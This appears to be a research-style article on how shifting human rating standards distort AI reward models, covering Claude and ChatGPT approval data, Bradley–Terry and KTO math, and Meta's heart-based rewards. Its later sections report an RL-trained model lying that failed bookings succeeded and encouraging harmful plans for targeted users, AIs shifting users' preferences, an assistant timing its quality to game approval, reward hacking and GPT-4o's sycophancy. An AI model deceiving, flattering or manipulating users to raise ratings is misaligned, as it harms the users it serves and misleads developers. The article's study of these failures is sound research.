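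*Who's in Charge?* gives monthly figures for users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, based on samples of about 43,000 ratings. The share of thumbs-up ratings fell to 72.8% in December 2024, then rose to 81.7% by April 2025 and 83.7% by October. Random variation in samples of this size is only about 0.2 points, so chance doesn't explain the rise of nearly 11 points.

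Better models are an obvious explanation for the higher ratings, but the people giving ratings and the conversations they rated also changed. Software development's share of rated conversations fell, while the shares of several personal topics rose. Anthropic's researchers suggest that programmers may have had fewer failures to complain about because the models improved. If so, better answers partly caused the change in topics, and adjusting for that change would understate the real improvement.

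Approval can also rise when answers are bad for the user. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations that could give people false beliefs or lead them to leave moral judgements and personal decisions to the AI. These conversations became more common during the period, and users approved of them more often than average. But they can explain only a small part of the rise, because they made up less than 10% of rated conversations throughout. Even if their share had grown from nothing to 10% and every one had received a thumbs-up, overall approval would have risen by less than three points.

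### Whether approval rose faster than quality

The rise in approval of ChatGPT and Claude doesn't contradict the harsher votes on Chatbot Arena. The Arena data stop in August 2024, before either rise begins. The Arena result also concerns unchanged models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic kept improving theirs. If answers improve faster than people's standards rise, approval goes up even as people become harder to please.

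To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the quality of Claude's answers follows a bell curve and users give a thumbs-up to every answer above some standard. An increase in approval from 72.8% to 83.7% then means average quality moved 0.38 standard deviations further above that standard. On the same assumptions, the change in the fourteen long-running Arena pairs means voters' standard rose by 0.29 standard deviations in 5.3 months.

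If Claude users' standards had risen at that pace from December 2024 to October 2025, they would have gone up by 0.54 standard deviations. The answers would then have had to improve by 0.92, more than twice the improvement implied by approval alone. If users had instead become more lenient by 0.2, the answers would have improved by only 0.18, and more than half of the apparent gain would have come from users' leniency. These figures are only illustrative, since Arena voters judge two answers at once and Claude users choose when to rate.

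There is some reason to think standards have kept rising. In the late-2025 survey by Awan and colleagues, 82% of respondents had used at least two AI assistants in the previous six months, so progress by one company could easily have changed what they expected from another. But the survey didn't follow anyone over time.

So far, there is no good evidence that approval of deployed assistants has risen faster than their quality. It could have happened unnoticed, because neither set of published figures tracks approval of an unchanged version. Rising approval of an old version of Claude or ChatGPT would be a much clearer sign of inflation than rising approval of the latest one.

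## What drifting ratings do to a reward model

A reward model is normally trained on the prompt, the answer and the human judgement, but not the date. If people's standards change while a developer is collecting data, the model can only fit the change using differences in the text. A general rise or fall in standards has little effect on choices between two answers, but it can distort thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and scores.

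### Why a shared shift cancels

Suppose raters come to expect more, so that every answer loses the same amount of value, c. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − c) − (r_B − c)) = σ(r_A − r_B).

The shift cancels out, so with the earlier scores of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, raters still choose A 73% of the time after both scores fall by 1. If the developer had collected thumbs-up clicks with probability σ(r_A − c) instead, approval of A would have dropped from 82% to 62%.

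The shift can differ from prompt to prompt and still leave comparisons unaffected. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged. For example, people could become much stricter about code and no stricter about poems without changing which answer they prefer, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

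The drawback of this protection is that comparisons have no natural zero, so developers have to pick one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes an early use of the method on GPT-3, shifted the rewards so that answers written by the project's labellers scored 0 on average. A positive score then means an answer is better than a typical labeller's, which may not be good enough for a user today.

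*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the same formula from annotators' biases. An annotator may overrate or underrate each answer, and picks A if its true lead over B exceeds the difference between the two biases. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if that difference varies randomly according to a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, centered on zero. A bias that applies equally to both answers cancels out, so drift causes trouble when it affects one answer more than the other.

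### How drift gets into comparisons

One way is for the scale to stretch. If a score is a baseline plus k times the quality, the baseline cancels when a developer subtracts one score from another, but k doesn't:

score_A − score_B = k × (quality_A − quality_B).

Changes in the gap between ratings matter when developers train on the size of the gap as well as on which answer was rated higher. The reward model for *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset of answers scored by AI, was trained to score the better answer higher by a margin that depended on the difference in ratings. The researchers rescaled the margins to between 0 and 1 because different datasets used different scales. The same mismatch can arise within one dataset if raters gradually change how they use the scale. Suppose each point comes to cover 1.5 times as much quality. Two answers that were two points apart are now about 1.3 points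 apart, so the developer trains the reward model to produce a smaller margin even though neither answer has changed.

People who simply choose between two answers don't use a rating scale, so a change in how they use one shouldn't affect their choice. But the difference they feel between the answers could shrink. Someone who has seen far better answers may find two mediocre ones almost alike and choose between them almost at random. If the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.5, the share choosing A drops from 73% to 62%. A model trained on equal amounts of old and new data would predict 68%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.74.

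The same answer still wins, but the size of the gap matters in the reinforcement learning step. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard result that, with a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the original odds of writing A over B by e^(gap/β). If β is 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4, and a gap of 0.74 multiplies them by 4.4. The policy would favour the better answer less strongly because people had found the difference less striking.

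Votes on unchanged AI models show little sign of this. The stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat through 2024. It fell in 2023, and one possible reason is that raters felt less difference between the models.

Drift can also get in when developers build pairs from scores given at different times. Take the earlier model of a rating, in which raters in year one add half a point out of leniency and raters in year two add nothing. An answer with a quality of 7.0 scores 4.0 in year one. A better answer to the same prompt, with a quality of 7.3, scores 3.8 in year two. A developer who pairs them will label the worse answer as the winner, because

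score gap = quality gap + (leniency in year two − leniency in year one) = 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

Any new answer that is better by less than half a point loses in this way. If the quality differences between new and old answers follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one point, this happens in 19% of pairs. These errors all favour the older answer, so they don't average out as the dataset grows. Nobody could detect the problem from the finished dataset either, because a pair built from scores looks the same as a pair that someone judged side by side.

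### When expectations rise for one quality

The remaining problem affects even honest choices between two answers seen together. People might come to expect more accuracy from an assistant but not more warmth. Whether this changes their choices depends on how heavily they weigh disappointment.

Suppose answer A scores 3 for warmth and 1 for accuracy, and answer B scores 1 for warmth and 2 for accuracy. Raters compare each quality with their reference point for it, add up the surpluses, and subtract three times any shortfall. In the table, only the reference points and the weight on shortfalls change.

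| Warmth reference | Accuracy reference | Weight on shortfalls | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | A |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 − 6 = −3 | 1 − 3 = −2 | B |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 − 6 = −6 | −6 − 3 = −9 | A |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | A |

When people expect an accuracy of 3, they switch from the warm answer, A, to the accurate one. Both answers are as accurate as before, but they now fall short of what people expect, and each missing point of accuracy subtracts three times as much as an extra point used to add. If expected warmth rises by the same amount, people prefer A again. An uneven rise in expectations isn't enough by itself to cause the switch. In the last row, where shortfalls and surpluses count equally, raising expected accuracy to 3 lowers both answers' scores by three points, and A keeps its lead of 1.

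In this example, the switch happens only if shortfalls count more than twice as much as surpluses. Ethayarajh and colleagues give 2.25 as the median weight on losses in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiments with monetary gambles. At that weight, B would still win, but by only 0.25. Nobody has shown that people weigh a chatbot's inaccuracies as they weigh lost money, so the example shows only what could happen.

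A reward model that doesn't receive the date has to give each answer a single score. With the original lead of 1, raters choose A 73% of the time in the first period and 27% in the second. Given equal amounts of data from both, the best single prediction is 50%, so the model scores the answers equally, even though raters preferred one of them in each period. If 60% of the data came from the first period, A would score slightly higher, and the policy would favour A because the developer happened to collect more data in that period.

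Old judgements don't lose their influence as training goes on, either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives each pair's pull on the model as 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. Once the model scores B 1 point above A, a new pair that B won pulls with a strength of 0.27, while an old pair that A won pulls the other way with a strength of 0.73.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model, and gives an ignored date as one example. It proves that if every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, the pooled model ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons each answer wins against the others. This ranking can differ from one based on how much people value each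 answer on average. Suppose everyone prefers A by 0.1 in the 60% of comparisons from the first year, and prefers B by 3 in the other 40%. If people always choose the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and ranks first, even though B's average value is higher by 1.14.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, make the date explicit by letting the reward depend on time t:

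P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r_A,t − r_B,t).

They say the usual approach treats a change in preferences as label noise, and they propose a training method that gives old data less weight. Their tests simulate the change, for example by labelling some of the data with one existing reward model and the rest with another. The tests show how much ignoring a large reversal can harm the trained model, but they don't measure how often people's preferences reverse.

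The best real evidence on that comes from Chatbot Arena, where the share of votes won by stronger models stayed flat in 2024. But Chen and colleagues warn that this share is an average across many pairs and could hide opposite changes in individual ones. Accurate answers might have won more often against warm ones in some pairs and less often in others, with no overall trend.

### Old and new ratings in one pool

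Absolute ratings can go wrong without any such reversal. In the following hypothetical example, only the rate of change comes from real data. Suppose an assistant writes in one style in the first year and in a different but equally good style in the second. Users accept 85% of answers in the first year. Their standards then rise, and acceptance falls by 1.71 percentage points a month, the average rate that Chen and colleagues measured on unchanged models. After a year, acceptance has fallen by 20.5 points to 64.5%.

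A developer pools the two years and trains a reward model to predict acceptance from the text. The model learns that the older style does better, by

ln(0.85 / 0.15) − ln(0.645 / 0.355) = 1.73 − 0.60 ≈ 1.1

on the log-odds scale that such classifiers usually use. In other words, the odds of acceptance look about three times as high for the older style. The whole gap comes from the change in standards. A slower fall of 14 points, which is closer to what the Arena data imply for the period as a whole, would still leave a false gap of about 0.8.

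The effect on the policy depends on how the developer turns the prediction into a reward. If the reward is the log-odds and β is again 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of writing in the older style by nearly 10. If the reward is the predicted probability, the reward gap is only 0.205 and the odds rise by a factor of 1.5. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help in either case, because the developer would only get a more precise estimate of the false gap.

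If ratings were inflating, the same mistake would favour the newer style. If both styles had appeared equally often in both years, each would have an average acceptance of about 75%, and pooling would not distort their ranking. Chen and colleagues say that mixing labels from different periods can add noise to a fixed target. That is right when the mix of answers stays steady, but when styles change along with standards, mixing the labels favours one style over the other. Styles and standards probably often change together, because each new version of an assistant tends to write differently from the last and gets most of its ratings while it is in use.

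An obvious remedy is to tell the model the date. In a simple version, the developer fits

log-odds of acceptance = a + b × (newer style) + d × (second year)

and uses only b to compare the styles. This works if each style also has ratings from the other year. Even 100 first-year ratings of the newer style would put the standard error of b at about 0.28, small enough to expose a false gap of 1.1, though too large to detect a slight difference between the styles.

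Without any overlap, the model can't separate b from d. Every rating of the newer style comes from the second year, so the data determine only the sum, b + d = −1.1. The newer style may be just as good while standards rose (b = 0, d = −1.1), or much worse while standards stayed the same (b = −1.1, d = 0). It could even be better, if standards rose by more. All of these fit the data equally well. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. This would produce a definite answer by splitting the gap evenly between b and d, but the split would reflect the penalty rather than anything about users.

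Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain that separating two influences on people's judgements requires data containing all the relevant combinations of them. If two features always occur together, no method can tell their effects apart. They also warn about raters who write their own prompts. Medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and may also prefer more technical answers, so a model trained without information about who is asking can wrongly apply the experts' preferences to everyone. Users who arrive in different years may also differ in both their questions and their preferences, so the date can reflect several changes at once.

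Comparisons still need overlap. If raters compare old-style answers only with each other, and new-style answers only with each other, the rise in standards cancels within every pair, which avoids the false preference for the older style. But no pair shows how the two styles compare, so the developer could add any constant to all the new-style scores without changing the fit. The model will still predict a gap between the styles, based on whatever features they share rather than on direct comparisons.

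### What inflation destroys at the top of a scale

A shift that moves every score by the same amount is easy to undo once its size is known. If every answer has lost half a point, the developer can add it back. Inflation on a scale with a maximum is harder to undo, because scores already at the maximum can't rise with the rest.

Suppose raters start adding a point to every score on a five-star scale. A 2 becomes a 3 and a 3 becomes a 4, but a 4 and a 5 both become a 5. A better answer still never scores lower than a worse one, but subtracting the extra point later turns every 5 into a 4, including the ones that were originally 5s. A reward model trained on these scores has the same target for a good answer and an excellent one, so the policy gains nothing from writing the excellent one.

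In the online labour market where ratings rose for nine years, the share of jobs earning five stars grew from a third to 85%. The chance that two randomly chosen jobs both had five stars therefore rose from about 11% to 72%. A developer who built comparisons from scores like the later ones would have to discard at least 72% of the pairs as ties.

Thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings have a ceiling too. The table shows how many ratings of each answer a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting that one answer is better than another by 0.2 standard deviations of quality, at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that perceived quality follows a bell curve and that people accept any answer above their standard.

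| Acceptance of the weaker answer | Acceptance of the better answer | Ratings needed per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.7% | about 2,000 |
| 85% | 89.2% | about 1,000 |
| 64.5% | 71.6% | about 670 |

The difference in quality is the same in every row. When people accept nearly everything, most of that difference lies above their standard, so a thumbs-up can't register it. A rise in standards can therefore make each click more informative. In the example with two styles, the second year's ratings distinguished answers better than the first year's, even though combining the two years produced a false preference. Once acceptance falls below about 50%, further rises in standards make clicks less informative, and when people approve of almost nothing, clicks are uninformative again.

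### Meta's reward model for hearts

Heart reactions on Meta's chatbot are close to that lower extreme. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one. The Meta researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts were a better predictor of whether people would come back. Among new users, a first-day share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, so people who already liked the product may have been more likely both to leave a heart and to return.

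The reward model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, retrained to predict the chance of a heart from the reply and up to ten earlier turns of conversation. Before using it for training, the researchers checked whether it could forecast users' behaviour. They had it score ten assistant versions' replies to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when Meta had tested that version on real users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation.

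This check compared versions in A/B tests, which show different versions to different users over the same period. If users had become less willing to give hearts, the change would have affected both groups in each test. The result is therefore good evidence that the model could predict which version would get more hearts, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions of how often users give hearts would stay accurate from one year to the next.

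The researchers then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. In all three, the reward for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and the reward for safety had a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a moderate version and 0.3 for an aggressive one. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Result | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
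| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the baseline received only about 1,000 of them from a million prompts. The moderate version's gain could plausibly have been anything from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the aggressive version's from 18.7% to 37.4%.

The extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Replies became more cheerful without getting longer, and the versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in reply to gibberish, and said it again on the next turn. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users tended to leave a heart when they ended a pleasant conversation.

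This resembles the false preference for an older style, except that the confounder is the moment in the conversation rather than the year. The end of an enjoyable chat often prompted both a goodbye and a heart, so the reward model learned to score goodbyes highly. Replies that refused a request received few hearts in the training data, so the model gave lower scores even to proper refusals. Filtering the data helped only slightly, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. They found the model poor at telling true answers from false ones and considered it useful mainly for tone. A policy trained on clicks may also learn to flatter users.

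The paper doesn't report whether users' willingness to leave hearts changed over time. Rebalancing the data to 10% hearts wouldn't have corrected for such a change, because rebalancing adds about 4.7 to every reply's log-odds of getting a heart and so leaves the differences between replies unchanged. If users had left hearts twice as readily in one month as in another, the reward model would still have scored phrases typical of the first month too highly.

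### The reference point in Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

The vocabulary of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a popular training method for binary feedback, suggests that it deals with changing expectations directly. Ethayarajh and colleagues based it on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer, and it trains the policy without a separate reward model. On models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat a leading method that trains directly on comparisons.

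KTO defines the reward of an answer y to a prompt x by how much more likely the policy has become to write it since training began:

r = ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the current policy and π_ref is a fixed copy, usually from the start of training. If the policy is now 7.4 times as likely to write an answer, r is 2. The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the answers the policy itself would write. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then tries to increase

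σ(β(r − z₀)) for desirable answers and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for undesirable ones.

So z₀ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting copy. It contains no information about what users have come to expect. The policy and the copy are identical when training starts, so z₀ is 0 whether the labels come from easily pleased users in 2023 or demanding ones in 2026. Labels affect z₀ later, but only by moving the policy, and either praise or criticism can do that.

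Ethayarajh and colleagues justify the choice by assuming that people judge an answer against everything the model might have written. A user who has just switched from a better assistant has a different comparison in mind. The version used in practice is even further from anyone's expectations. Because calculating z₀ properly would be slow, the method pairs each prompt with an answer to a different prompt in the same small batch, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with 0. The researchers note that people's reference points are also biased, towards outputs they have recently rated, but a training batch doesn't record what any user has recently seen.

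The reference point does have a use. If the policy raises the reward of desirable answers crudely, by making many kinds of answer more likely, z₀ rises too and cancels the gain. Removing it lowered scores by 4.0 points on a test of mathematical word problems and by 3.6 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Ethayarajh and colleagues still recommend setting it to 0 in some cases. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, still describes the estimate from mismatched pairs, along with a variant of the method that leaves it out. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same reference point to train models on the results of running code, where there are no human expectations to track.

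Ethayarajh and colleagues show why a true reference point would be worth having. Raising the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount changes neither people's choices between those answers nor the best policy, but it does change how satisfied people are if the reference point stays fixed. Developers can't tell from comparisons alone whether a user was choosing between two pleasing answers or two disappointing ones. Training KTO on comparisons doesn't recover this information, because the usual conversion marks every winner as desirable and every loser as undesirable, however good or bad both were.

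When the labels come from real thumbs, the weights on the two kinds of label come closer to tracking users' standards than z₀ does. Suppose many people rate the same answer and a share p of them approve. With a weight of λ_D on desirable labels and λ_U on undesirable ones, KTO makes the answer more likely if

λ_D × p > λ_U × (1 − p), or p > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U).

With equal weights, the cutoff is 50%. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend adjusting the weights so that the desirable labels count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as the undesirable ones. At a ratio of 1, the cutoff equals the average approval rate in the data. If approval of every answer fell from 85% to 64.5%, a developer who reset the weights for the new data would lower the cutoff by the same amount, so the drop would do little damage.

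Pooling the two years undoes this. In the example of the two equally good styles, the average approval rate is about 75%, so the recommended ratios put the cutoff between 66% and 75%. The older style's approval rate, 85%, is above the cutoff, and the newer style's, 64.5%, is below it. KTO's reference point is 0 for both styles when training begins, and it would make the older style more likely and the newer one less likely.

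## What an AI system learns when approval depends on expectations

An assistant that someone uses every day influences the quality that person expects, because each good answer makes the next one less impressive. If developers train it to maximize approval over months, it could earn more approval by managing people's expectations as well as by giving good answers.

### A small model of approval over time

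Let q be the quality of the assistant's answers in a given period and m the user's reference point. Approval is still the difference between them, but the reference point now moves part of the way towards what the user has just received:

approval in period t = q_t − m_t

m_{t+1} = m_t + α(q_t − m_t)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the speed of adaptation. At 0.5, the reference point moves halfway to the latest quality each period.

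The second equation makes each change in the reference point equal to α times that period's approval. Adding up the changes over T periods gives

total approval = (m_{T+1} − m_1) / α.

Total approval therefore depends only on how far expectations have risen by the end. Recent answers influence expectations more than old ones, so later quality counts for more. Written in terms of quality, the same total is

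Σ (1 − α)^(T−t) × q_t − m_1 × (1 − (1 − α)^T) / α.

With three periods and α = 0.5, a unit of quality adds 0.25 to the total in the first period, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the third. The table compares three assistants that provide the same total quality, each starting from a reference point of 0.

| Quality in each period | Approval in each period | Total approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.75 | 1.25 |
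| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0, −0.5 | 0.5 |

Extra quality in any period raises total approval, so giving a worse answer never helps by itself. But giving up a unit of quality in the first period raises total approval if it lets the assistant provide more than a quarter of a unit extra in the third. Quality of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 produces total approval of 1.05, compared with 0.875 for the steady assistant, even though the user gets less quality overall (1.3 against 1.5). An AI tutor could do this by saving its clearest explanation for the last lesson.

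Lowering expectations beforehand also increases approval. In this example, every 0.2 taken off the starting reference point adds 0.35 to total approval. An assistant could lower expectations by warning users that it is bad at their kind of question. Such a warning may be true and useful, but a false one would increase approval by the same amount. The gain would be smaller if people also tend to like what they expect to be good, as they do according to Oliver's theory of satisfaction.

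The size of these incentives depends on α. In votes on unchanged AI models, voters were no harsher right after seeing a strong model, which suggests that a single answer hardly moves the reference point. If α is 0.01 per answer, the first of ten answers still has 91% of the weight of the last, so an AI system would gain very little by pacing quality within a conversation. The first of 300 answers has only about 5% of the weight of the last, so the gain from pacing quality over months could be large.

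The model doesn't account for disappointed users leaving, which would make early quality more valuable. Nie and colleagues, who trained Meta's social chat characters, ensured that at least 10% of their selected conversations were first turns because first impressions matter. Rival products can also raise expectations, which in this model lowers approval but doesn't change the advantage of later quality over earlier quality.

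### When training can reward this

These incentives affect an assistant only if its training or selection takes account of what happens after each answer. When developers train on single responses, the user's reference point is already fixed before the answer arrives, so the assistant can increase its reward only by pleasing the user now. It isn't penalized for raising the user's expectations of later answers. It could still learn to lower expectations and then exceed them within one reply, for example by calling a question extremely difficult before answering it.

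Unlike training on single responses, training over long interactions gives an early answer credit or blame for later ratings. Choosing between versions by how many users come back can have a similar effect, even if each version was trained on single responses.

Meta's system for social characters combined training on single replies with tests of use over a week. In the reinforcement learning step, Nie and colleagues kept the earlier conversation fixed and trained only the final reply. They then compared versions in week-long A/B tests that measured how regularly and how much people used the characters. A version would do better in such a test if its replies on Monday brought people back on Friday, whatever the reason.

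This kind of selection is a much weaker search than training. Meta released eight versions after the public launch, so a habit such as saving the best replies for later would have had to arise by chance before a test could favour it. There is no evidence that any version succeeded this way.

A short test can also exaggerate a real improvement, because users judge the new version by expectations they formed with the old one. If α is 0.1 per day, a one-unit improvement raises approval by an average of 0.75 over the first week, but by only 0.04 on day 31.

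Retention tests can still help detect when a policy has learned to raise its reward-model scores without pleasing users, as happened with V12, one of Meta's versions. The reward model trained on user traffic scored V12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50–65%. But in the live test, people used the characters about as regularly as before, and the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

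### When an AI can change what people want

An AI can change more about its users than their expectations. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning to cover such changes. In the standard version, a system takes actions that move it between states, and one fixed reward function scores every step. The extended version adds the person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how they judge the AI's actions. The AI can alter this state, and the scoring changes with it.

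In one of their examples, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so he scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI maximises Bob's approval as he gives it, converting him is the best policy over three or more steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the AI can cause one irreversible change in a person. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, causing the change is optimal when the planning horizon is long enough.

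A short horizon isn't a reliable protection, though. Clickbait gets an immediate click but makes people trust later recommendations less, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. A longer horizon lets the system account for delayed harms like this one, but it also lets the system gain from influencing people in ways that lower its reward at first and raise it later.

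The researchers then compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count when a person's judgement changes.

| Standard used to judge the AI's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's standard at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person's final standard, applied to everything | Earlier objections to being influenced don't count |
| The person's initial standard | The AI holds people to wishes they may have outgrown |
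| The standards the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people develop better ones, and some bad influence still pays |
| The standard at each moment, with any influence on it forbidden | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| The standard at each moment, with later effects ignored | Clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan ahead |
| One standard chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push the person away from it |
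| Every standard the person could come to hold, all of which must prefer the result to having no AI | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

Another example shows why the initial standard can fail. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that served his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to using the final standard, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when its flattery or confident tone may already have swayed them.

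Even in the small model of approval, the assistants' scores depend on which reference point people use. If people judged each assistant's three answers by the reference point they ended up with, the improving assistant would score −0.375, the steady one 0.19 and the declining one 0.75. This reverses the earlier ranking, because the declining assistant leaves expectations lowest. Judged by the initial reference point, all three assistants score 1.5. If an assistant weren't allowed to influence expectations, it would have to give answers exactly as good as people expected, since anything better would raise the reference point.

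In this simple case, a fixed standard solves the problem. Subtracting 0 or 0.6 from the quality of every answer doesn't change which assistant is best, so all fixed reference points give the same result. Bob's two standards give different results because the AI has changed what he wants as well as how much he expects. An assistant could change people in both ways. A user who gets used to praise might enjoy each compliment less and also come to prefer praise to criticism. A fixed quality standard would deal with the first change, but someone would still have to decide whether the new preference should count.

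These constructed examples prove that each approach can fail, but they can't show how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI can help people whose preferences change, since people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the first detailed experiments on what a language model learns from user feedback. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers used KTO to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

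Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to make a booking, but the tool failed. Simulated users couldn't see the tool's output and tended to give poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another setting, it learned to encourage people who wanted its approval for taking drugs or committing violence.

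The researchers also found that when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognise those users from background details in the prompt. It encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average approval can't reveal this kind of failure, because 98% of users see nothing wrong.

An experiment by Williams and colleagues came close to the problem of a model influencing later ratings. Simulated users asked an assistant whether to do something risky, such as skipping a medicine. Those who went ahead reported enjoying it and rated the next reply more highly, so the assistant learned to play down the risks. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but it shows a model learning to change what a user does because doing so raises a later rating.

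Two remedies had mixed results. Adding existing safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little difference between the manipulative models and the original.

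Most of the training covered only one or two turns, so slow changes in expectations did not affect it. The researchers also tried up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm. But training was unstable at that length, and they suspected their method was too weak. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether long-horizon training is safe.

The simulated users also followed prompts written to make some of them reward bad answers. The experiments show what a model can learn from such users, but not how common those users are. Later data from real products support part of the premise. Claude users approved of potentially harmful conversations more often than average, and users of Meta's chatbot rarely gave hearts to replies that refused a request. Neither result shows a deployed assistant singling out vulnerable people.

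### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of user approval misleading a developer. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed ChatGPT's memory, and used more recent data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem.

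Checks before release gave conflicting results. Automated evaluations and an A/B test with a small number of users looked good. In their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users in the test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. However, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to flatter people and prolong conversations.

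OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company gave favourable numbers more weight than the impressions of some of its expert testers and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

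The episode shows that short-term approval can mislead developers, but not that ratings drift over time. The model had changed, the episode lasted only days, and nobody compared old and new ratings of an unchanged model. A shift in users' standards wouldn't explain the favourable A/B test either, since it would have affected both versions.

It is less clear why the update did well in testing but badly in public. In Fortune, the Vox writer Kelsey Piper guessed that it was "a New Coke phenomenon", after the Coca-Cola recipe that won taste tests in the 1980s but angered customers. Flattery might similarly please people in small doses and then become tiresome.

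That would fit the small model, with people getting used to praise. But the higher daily return rate suggests that people in the test hadn't tired of it yet. The loudest critics may also have had different tastes from the typical test user. Without data on the same people before and after they got used to the update, Piper's explanation remains a guess.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This could help reduce answers that please people today but harm them next week. But if OpenAI measured long-term satisfaction as total approval over months and trained on it, the model would have an incentive to manage people's expectations. The statement doesn't define long-term satisfaction, so it is unclear whether OpenAI planned to measure it this way.

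### When a falling score looks like a worse model

Rising standards can also mislead a developer whose model hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues looked separately at 18 unchanged models that Chatbot Arena voters had judged often. For 17 of them, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose significantly, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. A company tracking only its own model's acceptance rate would usually have concluded that the model had got worse.

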